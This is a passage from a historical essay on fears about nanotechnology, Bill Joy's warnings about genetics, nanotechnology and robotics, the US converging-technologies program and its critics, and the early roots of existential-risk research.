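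In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), dealt with gray goo mainly in an annex. The two academies found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such self-replicating machines were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists in developing them. This was good evidence that regulators did not need to prepare for gray goo soon, but weaker evidence that no one could ever build it.

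The academies were more concerned about tiny manufactured particles, which companies were already making and which might be toxic if inhaled. They recommended that regulators treat these particles as new chemicals, and that companies avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible until scientists knew more. Policymakers elsewhere had similar priorities. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* called the health and environmental effects of these materials the only nanotechnology policy issue on which a broad consensus seemed to be forming.

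Seven weeks before the report came out, Drexler had also argued that gray goo deserved less attention, but for a different reason. In "Safe exponential manufacturing", published in *Nanotechnology*, Chris Phoenix and Drexler (2004) argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. The molecular machines could be fixed parts of a factory that used prepared chemicals and took instructions from an outside computer. No part could move about on its own, live off natural resources or gradually mutate. Such a factory would also be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of independent machines.

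Production could still grow exponentially, because a factory could make the parts for another factory. If each one took a day to build a copy of itself, a single factory could become 8.6 billion in 33 days. But people would have to supply each factory with materials and power, and could stop the growth by withholding them. Such factories removed the economic reason for building the replicators that Drexler had warned about in 1986, and with it the most likely route to an accident.

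*Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the press release for the paper, acknowledged that gray goo remained physically possible. Phoenix and Drexler thought that someone could build a dangerous replicator, though it would be very difficult and there would be little incentive to do it. They thought governments should prohibit it. Newspapers had trouble reporting this position. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that one newspaper had him saying there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, warning of powerful weapons. He called gray goo "an obsolete distraction" from more serious concerns.

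Factories that could double their own number could also quickly produce conventional weapons, which would not copy themselves. Governments had far more reason to pay for those than for a replicator that might destroy its owner. Phoenix and Drexler therefore concluded that people should treat the dangers of molecular manufacturing mainly as a problem of military competition and arms control.

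## Why did Bill Joy treat genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as one danger?

Bill Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, was its chief scientist, and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) could make humans extinct, and that people should give up some research in these fields. The essay appeared in *Wired*, a magazine known for its enthusiasm about technology. As the issue went on sale, the journalist John Markoff (2000) reported that Joy was departing from the industry's usual optimism.

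Most of the dangers Joy described were familiar to readers of Drexler and Moravec. He added the argument that they were a single problem because all three technologies might give a few people the power to destroy everyone.

### A conversation in a hotel bar

In the autumn of 1998, Joy was sitting with the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar after a conference when Ray Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Searle said this was impossible because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

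One passage in Ray Kurzweil's book The Age of Spiritual Machines troubled Joy more than the rest. It assumed that machines would one day do everything better than people, and described two possible results. In one, people leave more and more decisions to the machines, which decide better, until society is too complex for people to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide." In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. It might kill everyone else, persuade them to have fewer children, or keep them comfortable and powerless, like domestic animals. Joy learned only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning.

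Joy found support in a new book by Moravec, who compared robots to the North American mammals that crossed into South America when the two continents joined. Those mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would similarly bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He thought taxes and laws could delay this, perhaps for a long time.

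Joy then flew to Los Angeles to consult Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose judgment he trusted. Hillis told him the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That did not reassure Joy, because Kaczynski's first scenario also happens gradually.

Joy had read Drexler in the 1980s and raised ethical concerns about nanotechnology at a conference in 1989, but physicists then convinced him that it might not work. His worry returned in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made from individual molecules were now practical. Joy had expected Moore's law to reach physical limits around 2010, but he now thought it could continue until 2030. He also thought the breakthrough leading to assemblers was likely within 20 years. This prediction about assemblers did not follow from Hasslacher's news, because a molecule can work as a switch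 without being able to build anything.

### Knowledge as a weapon

Joy's argument has five steps:

1. Engineered organisms, molecular machines and robots can copy themselves, or will be able to, so a single release could cause enormous damage.
2. Making them will take knowledge, but no rare materials or large plants.
3. Knowledge is easy to copy, and nobody can take it back once it is out.
4. Individuals and small groups will therefore gain destructive power that only states used to have.
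5. Defenses will not be ready in time, or will be as dangerous as what they are meant to stop.

Joy called the danger in the first four steps "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" to distinguish it from twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction.

In Joy's argument, copying affects how much harm one release can do, and the spread of knowledge affects how many people could cause a release. Joy gave no figures for either, but simple arithmetic shows why the number of people matters even if almost all of them are harmless. Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent.

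The table shows how Joy compared the new technologies with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

| | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Main developers | Government laboratories, for military use | Companies, for profit |
| Requirements | Rare materials and secret information, or large-scale production | Knowledge |
| Likely users | States | Also individuals and small groups |
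| Effect of one release | A bomb explodes once | One organism or machine can become many |
| Civilian and military work | Fairly easy to separate for nuclear technology | Hard to separate |

Biology belongs to both the older weapons and the newer technologies that Joy contrasts. Contagious pathogens copied themselves long before anyone could engineer them, so his contrast between old weapons that explode once and new ones that multiply applies only to nuclear and chemical weapons. Genetic engineering might change who can make a dangerous pathogen and how harmful it is.

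### Giving up dangerous knowledge

Joy considered two alternatives before proposing relinquishment. One was to settle other planets, but he objected that most people would be left behind and that the same dangers might follow the settlers. The other was to build defenses, such as the "active shield" Drexler had proposed, in which molecular machines would act as an immune system and protect the living world from hostile replicators. Joy thought such a shield might attack the living world itself, as a faulty immune system attacks the body.

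Joy applied the same objection to defenses against genetic engineering and robotics without examining any particular defense, and this was the weakest part of his case. Vaccines and clean water also protect people from self-copying organisms, and their side effects are far less harmful than the diseases.

Joy used "relinquishment" to mean limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His main precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. He thought American officials had understood that such weapons would be hard to invent but easy for others to copy. International conventions banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. He also described a failed 1946 proposal by the United States to place nuclear weapons work under an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the plan,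 and an arms race began.

The biological precedent is less encouraging than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. The convention has never had an inspection system, and negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001. The precedent shows that a country can give up a weapon it does not think it needs, but also that a country can hide a large violation of a treaty that has no inspections.

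Joy acknowledged that inspection would be harder for GNR than for nuclear weapons, because nuclear tests are easy to detect and radioactivity is easy to measure. Inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden work from ordinary commercial research in both laboratories and computer networks. Companies would need new legal protection for their inventions because they would have to reveal their secrets to inspectors. Scientists would have to swear something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* doubted that the scheme was practical.

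Joy never listed the research he wanted people to give up. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, an interview with Reiss (2003), he stood by the essay but said it would have been less striking if he had proposed solutions. He had written two book manuscripts since the essay, the second about remedies, but was holding off on publishing because he was not satisfied with his remedies. By then he wanted scientists to police themselves, and thought only a catastrophe would persuade them to accept limits.

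### Does copying really unite the three?

Living things replicate themselves, but self-replication in nanotechnology was only a proposal. Four years after Joy's essay, Phoenix and Drexler argued that factories could do the same work without free-living replicators. Joy's evidence that replication might be easier than people thought was a short protein fragment that helps to assemble copies of itself. Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had written a thesis on self-replicating machines, answered Joy almost paragraph by paragraph in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000). He compared the fragment to a growing crystal. The fragment needs carefully prepared ingredients and cannot build anything else. Von Neumann had proposed a machine that could build whatever its instructions described, but half a century later nobody had built one.

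Self-replication contributes least to the danger from robots. A robot that built another would need metal, chips, electricity and a supply chain, and people could interrupt any of these. Kaczynski's two scenarios don't require robots to reproduce. In the first, people lose control because machines make better decisions, and in the second because an elite no longer needs workers. Moravec's robots multiply, but they displace people by outcompeting them. In all three cases the danger comes from intelligence, which a plague or a swarm of molecular machines would not need to cause harm.

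Joy connected the two kinds of danger by writing that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be "only a small step to a robot species". He paid less attention to the possibility that a machine mind could multiply more easily as software, by spreading across existing computers instead of building robots. He thought uncontrolled copying on computer networks could at worst disable machines or bring down a network, because the programs he had in mind were not intelligent.

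Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough to use these technologies also fits robotics poorly. Training the leading AI systems requires data centers that small groups cannot afford, so AI resembles nuclear weapons at this stage. But a trained model is a file, and once its developer publishes it, anyone can copy it, which makes it more like the knowledge-based weapons Joy described.

The three technologies do not share one mechanism, but they have more in common in how people develop them. Companies compete to sell them, and people can use the same research to cure or to kill. This supports Joy's claim that controlling them would be unusually difficult, but the same controls might not work for all three.

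### Could society slow technology down?

Two early critics were John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of "tunnel vision". They argued that he followed each technology forward as if nothing else would affect it and treated every step after the first as easy. Forecasters in the 1950s had similarly promised a nuclear power plant in every home, but protests, accidents, regulations and treaties slowed the growth of nuclear power almost to a stop. Genetically modified crops had seemed just as unstoppable until consumers refused to buy them.

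These examples show that technology does not develop by itself, but both involve large, visible organizations. A regulator can find a nuclear plant, and a boycott can hurt a company that sells seeds. Neither regulation nor a boycott would stop a small group working in secret, which was the case Joy thought was new.

In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) argued that replication depends on the environment. A fast-growing seaweed was spreading across the Mediterranean floor, but only because it had found suitable conditions and no predators. A virus that kills too efficiently runs out of hosts. People can also change the conditions, as they did with sanitation, health codes and disease tracking. Brown and Duguid expected the first artificial replicators to be fragile and to depend on special environments that people controlled.

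This is a good argument against gray goo arising by accident, but a weaker one against a deliberately made pathogen, because human bodies already provide a suitable environment. A natural virus has to leave enough hosts alive to persist, but someone trying to kill as many people as possible would not care whether the virus survived afterward.

Brown and Duguid also warned that exaggerated threats do harm of their own. Thomas Malthus had calculated that by 2000 population would grow 256-fold while food production grew only ninefold. Population actually grew about sixfold and food kept pace, but his forecast had helped justify harsh treatment of the poor. Brown and Duguid thought fear of new technologies might similarly make civil liberties seem expendable. They wanted society to invent new institutions, as Americans had in the early twentieth century and again after the atomic bomb. They admitted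 that warnings like Joy's could help bring this about.

Their reassurances about robots are no longer reliable. In 2000 they wrote that machines could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language or common sense of a five-year-old. The AI systems of 2026 learn from data and converse fluently.

### Narrower limits

Kurzweil largely agreed with Joy about the dangers and had helped to make him aware of them. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) expected that ordinary college laboratories would soon be able to create pathogens more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he thought Joy's remedy was too broad. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of miniaturization in many industries, so there was no single project to stop. Giving up whole fields would deny treatment to sick people and be economic suicide for any country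 that did it. It would also drive the research underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with the expertise.

Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would give up only particular designs, such as the free-living replicators that the Foresight Institute's guidelines already ruled out. He also wanted replicators to depend on instructions from a secure central computer, but acknowledged that this safeguard could not work for natural organisms, which carry their own instructions. This proposal, his most specific, therefore offered the least protection against the biological danger that he and Joy both expected first.

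He relied on regulation, police surveillance and defensive technology against other dangers, and used computer viruses as a test case. People had once feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, yet the damage was far below 0.1 percent of the benefit from computers. He answered the objection that computer viruses do not kill anyone by saying that people would defend themselves much harder against something that did. That is probably true, but computer security improves when people repair weaknesses after attacks, and nobody could learn from an attack that killed everyone. Joy later told Reiss that people were just lucky that nobody had yet sent around a virus that erased their disk drives.

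Other critics thought that relinquishment would fail however well it was designed. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, Max More pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He argued that they had even less chance of stopping every company and hidden group from working on GNR, and that trying to do so by force would create a dystopia. This is a serious objection to a complete ban, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so imperfect controls can still greatly reduce a danger.

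The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that people cannot foresee the consequences of inventions. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him asking whether cars have been good or bad for society, which people still cannot settle. But relinquishment does not always require such a broad judgment. A government can ban the creation of a more contagious smallpox virus without deciding whether biotechnology as a whole is good.

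Toth-Fejel likewise thought that outside instructions would keep self-replicating machines under control. But he called engineered microbes a deep though temporary vulnerability, and he thought malice was a greater danger than accidents. On both points he came closer than Joy to later researchers' ranking of these risks. He also argued that nobody could program intelligence without first understanding it. The success of neural networks has refuted that, because they learn abilities that their designers cannot fully explain.

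### What has held up

Joy forecast a breakthrough to assemblers within 20 years, but none had come by 2020. In *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, James Pethokoukis dismisses Joy's nanomachines as still science fiction and finds gene editing more promising than frightening. He quotes a 2009 *Wired* update that called the essay "a hair-raising intellectual trip from Kurzweil to Kaczynski". Pethokoukis considers the essay a harmful example of gloom about technology and suggests that it may have discouraged the US government from pursuing Drexler's machines. He offers no direct evidence for this, and Smalley's objections are at least as plausible a reason.

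Joy's warning about biology has held up much better. He expected great benefits too, so the promise of gene editing does not contradict it. In a later interview with the journalist Steven Levy, excerpted by Afflictor, he said that "the really dangerous nanotech is genetic" because it is compatible with human biology and can therefore be contagious. The relevant knowledge has also become easier to get. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new AI models because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little training make biological weapons.

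Joy was wrong, though, that knowledge alone would be enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological weapons still failed. Laboratory work requires practical skill, equipment and materials, some of which governments can control. AI can provide some of the expert advice such a group would lack, so this barrier is probably lower than in 2000, but it has not disappeared.

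Joy told Levy that he saw danger in AI as well. He did not know how to slow it down, and had decided to work on clean technology because he was better at inventing things than at lobbying.

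## What did governments want from converging technologies, and what did critics fear?

In December 2001, twenty months after Bill Joy urged scientists to give up some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, US officials held a workshop on how to merge a similar group of fields faster. They hoped this would make people healthier and more capable, the economy more productive and the military stronger. Most of their critics asked who would own the new powers and whom the owners would use them on, while few talked about extinction.

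### Four fields at one scale

The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Commerce sponsored the workshop. About 80 people came from universities, companies, federal agencies and military laboratories. Their report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (Roco and Bainbridge, 2002), appeared online that June and ran to more than 400 pages. Its editors were Mihail Roco, a senior adviser at the NSF who led the government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, and William Sims Bainbridge, an NSF sociologist who had studied religious movements and spaceflight. The report's conclusions were the participants' own and not official policy, but senior officials from the White House and both sponsoring agencies had opened the workshop.

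The report's thesis was that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC) unite at the nanoscale, or billionths of a meter. Cells, computer chips and brains all consist of atoms and molecules. Engineers who could control matter at that scale could in principle work across all four fields, for example by joining a nerve cell's molecules to an artificial sensor to restore someone's sight.

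Jim Thomas's critical article *Future Perfect?* (May 2003) summarized the reasoning as a chain: DNA controls how cells make proteins, proteins may determine an organism's health and behavior, and individuals' behavior largely determines how a society behaves. Whoever controlled molecules could therefore influence everything further up the chain.

Roco and Bainbridge arranged the report under six themes: the overall potential of convergence, human cognition and communication, health and physical abilities, the performance of groups and societies, national security, and the unification of science and education.

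The organizers asked for projects that could work within 10 to 20 years. The most ambitious was the Human Cognome Project, which would map the human mind as biologists had just mapped the human genome. Some participants thought people might eventually upload "aspects of individual personality to computers and robots." But a mind is much harder to map than a genome, because the connections in a brain differ from person to person and change as the person learns, while a person's genome is nearly the same in every cell and changes little over a lifetime. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

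Another proposal, the Communicator, was an electronic companion that would teach its user and make dealings with other people easier. It would monitor signs such as heartbeat and sweating, reveal the user's inner state to others, and adjust the information the user received to reduce stress. Other participants wanted a science of "memes", or units of culture, that would classify cultures as biologists classify species. The workshop took place less than three months after the September 11 attacks, and contributors from the NSF thought such a science could help with "challenges to American cultural supremacy". They also saw value in a digital library on Islamic culture and how it "evolves and divides".

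Roco and Bainbridge made their promises conditional on "proper attention to ethical issues and societal needs", but they were optimistic that people would settle those issues easily. When they discussed the power to control the genes of people, animals and crops, they wrote that "widespread consensus about ethical, legal, and moral issues will be built in the process." The report also contained the argument that an "overwhelming US technological advantage" would make war less likely. According to *Converging NBIC Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2006), a critical assessment of the project, its promoters even held out the prospect of world peace and "a higher level of compassion and accomplishment".

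They were just as confident about intelligent machines. They expected robots and software agents to become far more useful because these would work in ways compatible with human goals and personalities. They also expected fast direct links between brains and machines. This was close to Vinge's intelligence amplification, but it left out his doubts. Wiener and Good had raised the problem of giving a machine the right goals, and nobody had yet solved it. When the report came out, the technology news site CNET noted that some critics worried about "supersmart robots".

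### Counting words

ETC Group, a Canadian-based organization that campaigned for a moratorium on nanotechnology, replied in the spring of 2003 with *The Strategy for Converging Technologies*, which renamed NBIC "BANG", for bits, atoms, neurons and genes. The fields hoped to use these units to control knowledge, matter, the mind and life respectively. ETC Group saw "a coup by atomtechnologists" rather than a merger of equals, with the atomtechnologists claiming that the other sciences depended on theirs.

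It also objected to the choice of participants. Helping disabled people was one of the workshop's main aims, but only two participants were disabled. Only a handful were women, and none came from civil society or from an intergovernmental organization outside the United States.

ETC Group then searched the report for words that might show its authors' priorities, counting variants of each word and checking the context.

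| Words counted, with variants | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Defense, military, war | 210 |
| Disease | 97 |
| Productivity, efficiency | 91 |
| Ethics, morality | 90 |
| Terrorism | 32 |
| Poverty, hunger | 7 |
| Risk | 6 |
| Human rights | 2 |
| Governance | 0 |
| Precautionary principle | 0 |
| Public consultation | 0 |

The precautionary principle is the idea that a serious possible harm can justify restricting a technology before scientists have proved that the harm will occur. Stronger versions require developers to first show that a technology is safe.

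The contrast between 210 and 6 is striking but hard to interpret. In a 400-page report, 210 mentions is about one every two pages, and national security was one of the report's six themes. Writers can discuss danger without using the word "risk", and governance by writing about laws or regulators. The term "precautionary principle" was also much more common in European policy than in American policy. ETC Group warned that counting was no substitute for reading, and it did not count the same words in any comparable report, so a reader cannot tell which numbers are unusual.

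ETC Group's reading of the report is better evidence. The group found considerable discussion of ethics, but almost all the discussion of risk was about risks to businesses or the military. It also found remarks about educating the public, but very little about letting the public help decide. These findings support the complaint that the participants treated the public as future customers to be sold on decisions already made.

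ETC Group proposed an International Convention on the Evaluation of New Technologies, to be negotiated through the United Nations. Countries would use it to track and evaluate new technologies and their products, and then accept or reject them. ETC Group wanted a permanent process that could reach different verdicts on different inventions, whereas Joy started with a kind of knowledge to give up.

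Such a process would have had to judge everything from mood-sensitive cosmetics to brain implants and weapons, which require very different tests. It would also have needed cooperation from the countries furthest ahead. American officials who hoped convergence would secure a military and economic lead had little reason to give other countries a veto over it. UN members never adopted the convention.

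### Engineering for the mind

The European Commission took notice of the American workshops in 2003 and set up an expert group of 25 people that December. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, was its rapporteur and drafted its report from the members' discussions and papers. The group submitted the report in July 2004, the same month as the British academies' report on nanotechnology.

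The group defined converging technologies as fields that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal" (Nordmann, *Converging Technologies*, 2004). Under this definition, improving human performance is one of many possible goals. A researcher in Norway had suggested combining genomics, environmental science and economics to make waters produce more salmon. The group's own examples included language processing, the treatment of obesity and "intelligent dwelling".

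Since somebody has to choose the goal, the group wanted the choice to be deliberate and public. Social scientists, ethicists and people affected by the research would help choose goals from the start, instead of reacting to finished products. The group called this approach "Converging Technologies for the European Knowledge Society". Its 16 recommendations included a permanent observatory to monitor research on convergence, a wider mandate for ethics committees, and a "strict line" between European research and military ambitions.

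The group also proposed that researchers concentrate on engineering *for* the mind and body instead of engineering *of* them. A device that warns people about their health, or a room that helps them make better decisions, changes their surroundings, whereas an implant meant to give a healthy person new abilities changes the person. The distinction is hard to maintain even in the group's own examples, such as a Swedish project to build an artificial hand that a patient would control through electrodes or chips in the nervous system. Few people would object to restoring a lost ability this way, but the surgeon still has to alter the body, so it is more useful to distinguish restoring ordinary abilities from going beyond them.

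Engineering the surroundings is not automatically safe either. Nordmann wrote that people might give up more and more freedom and responsibility to "a mechanical world that acts for them." The better the technology worked, the less they would notice that they depended on it. Butler and Kaczynski had both predicted a similar gradual dependence.

The group doubted some of the grander American promises. It compared planners of brain enhancement to someone who fits an artificial leg without understanding how people walk. It also argued that some problems have no purely physical solution. As an example, it imagined sensors that constantly measured people's health and suggested treatments, so that people rarely needed a doctor. Some patients are ill partly because they lack attention, and they might feel worse after a machine told them that nothing was wrong. But the group conceded that a simulated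 doctor with unlimited time to listen might serve such patients better than the existing system.

According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of a later European project on the subject, people came to regard the group's approach as the European Union's official one. But several Commission officials pursued their own, largely unrelated ideas.

### A science or a funding program?

If a shared goal makes technologies converge, then convergence is partly the work of funders. Nordmann wrote that it always involves setting an agenda, and the American project fits that description. The officials behind it had already persuaded President Clinton's White House to launch the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. Thomas reported that federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $463 million in 2001 to an expected $710 million in 2003. A theory that put the nanoscale at the base of every other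 science gave those officials another reason to ask for money.

The theory could be true whatever the officials' interests were, and the four fields did share tools. Faster computers let biologists sequence the human genome quickly and gave neuroscientists new ways to image the brain. Brain research influenced artificial neural networks. But much of this was older than the program, as Rosenblatt's Perceptron and Good's 1965 paper show. *Converging NBIC Technologies for Improving Human Performance* also points to a 2001 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on "synergies" between biology, nanotechnology and computing.

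The claim of unity at the nanoscale is weaker. Everything in these fields consists of atoms, but it does not follow that controlling atoms brings control of everything else. The same program can run on very different chips, and a complete description of the atoms in one chip would be little help in finding a mistake in the program. A neuroscientist might know every molecule in a person's brain and still not know what a sentence means to that person. At each step from DNA to society, a description of the lower level leaves out causes that operate at the higher one, such as upbringing, language and law.

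Later evidence supports a modest version of convergence. Nanowerk (2008) described a study by Christopher Coenen for the German parliament, which reported, based on counts of scientific publications, that fields were converging in a number of areas. Researchers borrowing useful methods from neighboring fields would produce this pattern, so it does not show that four fields were becoming one. The term "converging technologies" therefore described some real scientific exchanges, but the single movement with a single purpose was mostly a program for funding research.

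### When an "if" turns into a "then"

Nordmann later came to think that critics of convergence were helping its promoters. By debating whether people should have a right to brain enhancements, they made the enhancements seem certain to arrive. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objected to this habit on both sides of the debate.

Nordmann attacked sentences that start with a possible technology and end with a problem that demands attention now. In such sentences, he wrote, "an imagined future overwhelms the present." For example, it is reasonable to say that if doctors could ever stop aging, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann thought that in practice this loses its "if" and becomes the claim that anyone who doubts such research is already complicit in murder, even though no one has shown that the treatment is possible.

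He gave three reasons to resist. People who drop the "if" mislead others about what is likely. They also waste ethical concern, which he called a scarce resource, on remote possibilities when existing technologies need attention. One such technology he cited was deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors or severe depression but can also alter a patient's mood. Finally, he argued that people cannot coherently imagine a better kind of human being. They can only imagine improving one trait at a time, such as memory or speed, as if a person were a product with a list of specifications.

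One of Nordmann's cases came from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-machine interfaces. Paralyzed patients could spell out messages at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute a few years later. The minutes suggested that if progress continued at a similar rate, patients might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann thought the forecast drew its credibility from Moore's law. It was too early, but not absurd. In 2023 two teams in California reported implants that turned paralyzed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, a little under half the speed of ordinary conversation. The implants detect attempts to move the muscles of speech, so the results don't resolve Nordmann's separate doubt about whether a machine could read thoughts.

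Nordmann complained that enthusiasts for enhancement had skipped the step of gathering strong evidence. He contrasted them with governments and the public, who had satisfied themselves that global warming was real before looking for ways to slow it. Nobody, he wrote, was asking for an ethics of life under water. By 2023 governments did have to consider something like that, when Australia and Tuvalu signed a treaty letting Tuvaluans move to Australia as the sea rises, but they had gathered strong evidence first.

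The blog post *Against nanoethics* quotes Nordmann making a more personal version of the complaint. He said that, as a citizen, he was "overtaxed" if he had to prepare for a world in which engineers could soon build anything the laws of nature allowed.

Other philosophers replied that if ethicists waited until a technology was likely, researchers would have no guidance during the years when it was easiest to change course. Whether an outcome deserves attention also depends on how bad it would be. A 1 percent chance of an event that would kill a billion people amounts to an expected loss of ten million lives. If ethical concern is scarce, people should direct it where it can do the most good, which may include some improbable outcomes. This is the best reply to Nordmann's argument about scarcity. It does not answer his first point, because people can prepare for an unlikely event only if they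 keep in mind how unlikely it is.

The dispute matters most for artificial intelligence. In a 2006 article, Nick Bostrom argued that anyone who pictured the world of 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false," and that people should therefore consider the possibility that such machines would exist. Nordmann compared this to creationists demanding that biologists disprove creationism, and accused Bostrom of treating an unproven idea as if it were as likely as not. But Bostrom needed only a probability too large to ignore, and the newest AI forecasts support him.

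Nordmann was closer to right about molecular manufacturing. He mentioned people who wanted to prepare for an age of abundance because it might arrive within 20 to 50 years, and nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler. His advice to ask how credible each vision is was sound, but he did not follow it for AI. He called the prospect incredible without examining the evidence about computers, and so grouped it with immortality.

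Ethicists still disagree about the value of speculation. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* makes an argument close to Nordmann's, that improbable examples can help test basic moral principles but can do harm in applied ethics by distracting from urgent problems. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, argued that speculation lets people notice values and ask questions they would otherwise miss. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, thought that some speculative work helps with present decisions and some does not try to, and that funders should not judge both kinds by their practical impact.

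### Too much danger to be careful?

Bainbridge rejected caution for a different reason. In a 2007 essay that he said did not necessarily represent the NSF's views, he argued that Western civilization was starting to collapse and so could not risk following the precautionary principle. He pointed to falling birth rates and the breakup of families, and said science was eroding the religious belief that had encouraged people to have children. He cited United Nations projections that 19 countries would each lose more than a million people by 2050, with Russia losing 41 million and Japan 18 million.

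Bainbridge saw two ways out. Religious movements with high birth rates could take over, which he expected to end scientific progress. Or people could build a new civilization around the converging technologies, in which biotechnology would let people of any age have children and computer networks would hold together families with many overlapping marriages. Human personalities might eventually travel to other stars as stored information, while people who preferred the traditional way of life could keep the Earth.

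Like Good's 1965 claim about human survival, this argument holds that a risky remedy is worth trying because doing nothing is dangerous. Such an argument can be valid, and doctors use it when they recommend a dangerous operation to a dying patient. But it works only if the patient is dying, the operation treats the disease, and no safer treatment is available.

Bainbridge's case is weak on each count. Birth rates have kept falling since he wrote, so he was right about the trend. But a population that shrinks by 1 percent a year takes about 69 years to halve, which leaves time to try safer policies. Forecasters have also been wrong about population trends, as von Foerster was with his doomsday date.

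It is also unclear whether Bainbridge's remedies would work. Most people who have few children do so by choice, and better fertility treatment would not change what they want. Bainbridge partly recognized this, writing that most people would have to deeply want to cooperate in raising children, and that humans would to some extent have to re-engineer themselves. His remedies would then require technology that changes people's desires, one of the powers ETC Group did not want anyone to have.

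### Harms that leave survivors

The critics' most common fear was inequality. Thomas, who worked for ETC Group, expected the benefits of convergence to be expensive and unevenly shared, and warned of "an ever-widening gulf between the improved and the unimproved." He and ETC Group also thought enhancement might become compulsory in practice. They pointed to US Supreme Court rulings that denied disability law's protection to people whose impairments could be corrected. If technology could correct more impairments, more people might lose their rights by declining it.

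Military use was a close second. ETC Group rejected the argument that American superiority would prevent wars, and expected new weapons to increase tension and conflict. It was especially worried about non-lethal weapons, because governments could use them to break up protests at home.

Critics also feared that these technologies would be used to control people's minds. An artificial companion that reads its user's emotions can also report them, and a science of memes could help a government shape public opinion. After a US court allowed prison officials to medicate a condemned man so that he would be sane enough to execute, Thomas asked how long it would be before officials saw political dissent as a "correctable impairment".

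The European group added that constant immersion in artificial surroundings might damage human integrity and autonomy. Nordmann did not think that human nature was fixed, although many people would call such damage a loss of human nature. He feared that people would come to see themselves as machines to upgrade and forget that abilities also depend on a society in which people can use them.

People would have to be alive to suffer any of these harms. Most of the harms would come from technology that worked as its owners intended, whereas Drexler's escaped replicators and Joy's engineered plagues would come from an accident or an attack. Containment and defenses might stop a plague, but they would not help people who couldn't afford an enhancement or whose government could read their moods. Those people would need legal rights and a say in how others used the technology.

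Survivors can also correct mistakes. In 2008 the US Congress changed the disability law to overturn the Supreme Court rulings that had alarmed ETC Group. Nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused human extinction, which is a strong reason to treat extinction as a separate problem, even for someone who thinks inequality is far more likely.

The separation is not complete, because Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk included a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Ordinary inequality would not meet that definition, but a worldwide government that could remove its subjects' ability to object, and pass that power to its successors, might meet it even if it killed no one.

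## How did these worries become the study of existential risk?

Most of the people who turned these worries into a field of study first argued about them on the Extropians' email list. Max More and Tom Bell had started the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988, and the list followed in 1991. Its members were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend the human body, mind and lifespan beyond their present limits. They discussed life extension, digital money, nanotechnology and superhuman machines. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part, as did Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford.

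Hardly any university employed people to study such questions in the 1990s, so the list served some of the purposes of an academic journal. Members checked one another's drafts for mistakes, as they did with Freitas's calculations about gray goo. But most had joined because they were enthusiastic about technology, and Yudkowsky at first mainly wanted superhuman machines to arrive sooner.

### "As fast as possible"

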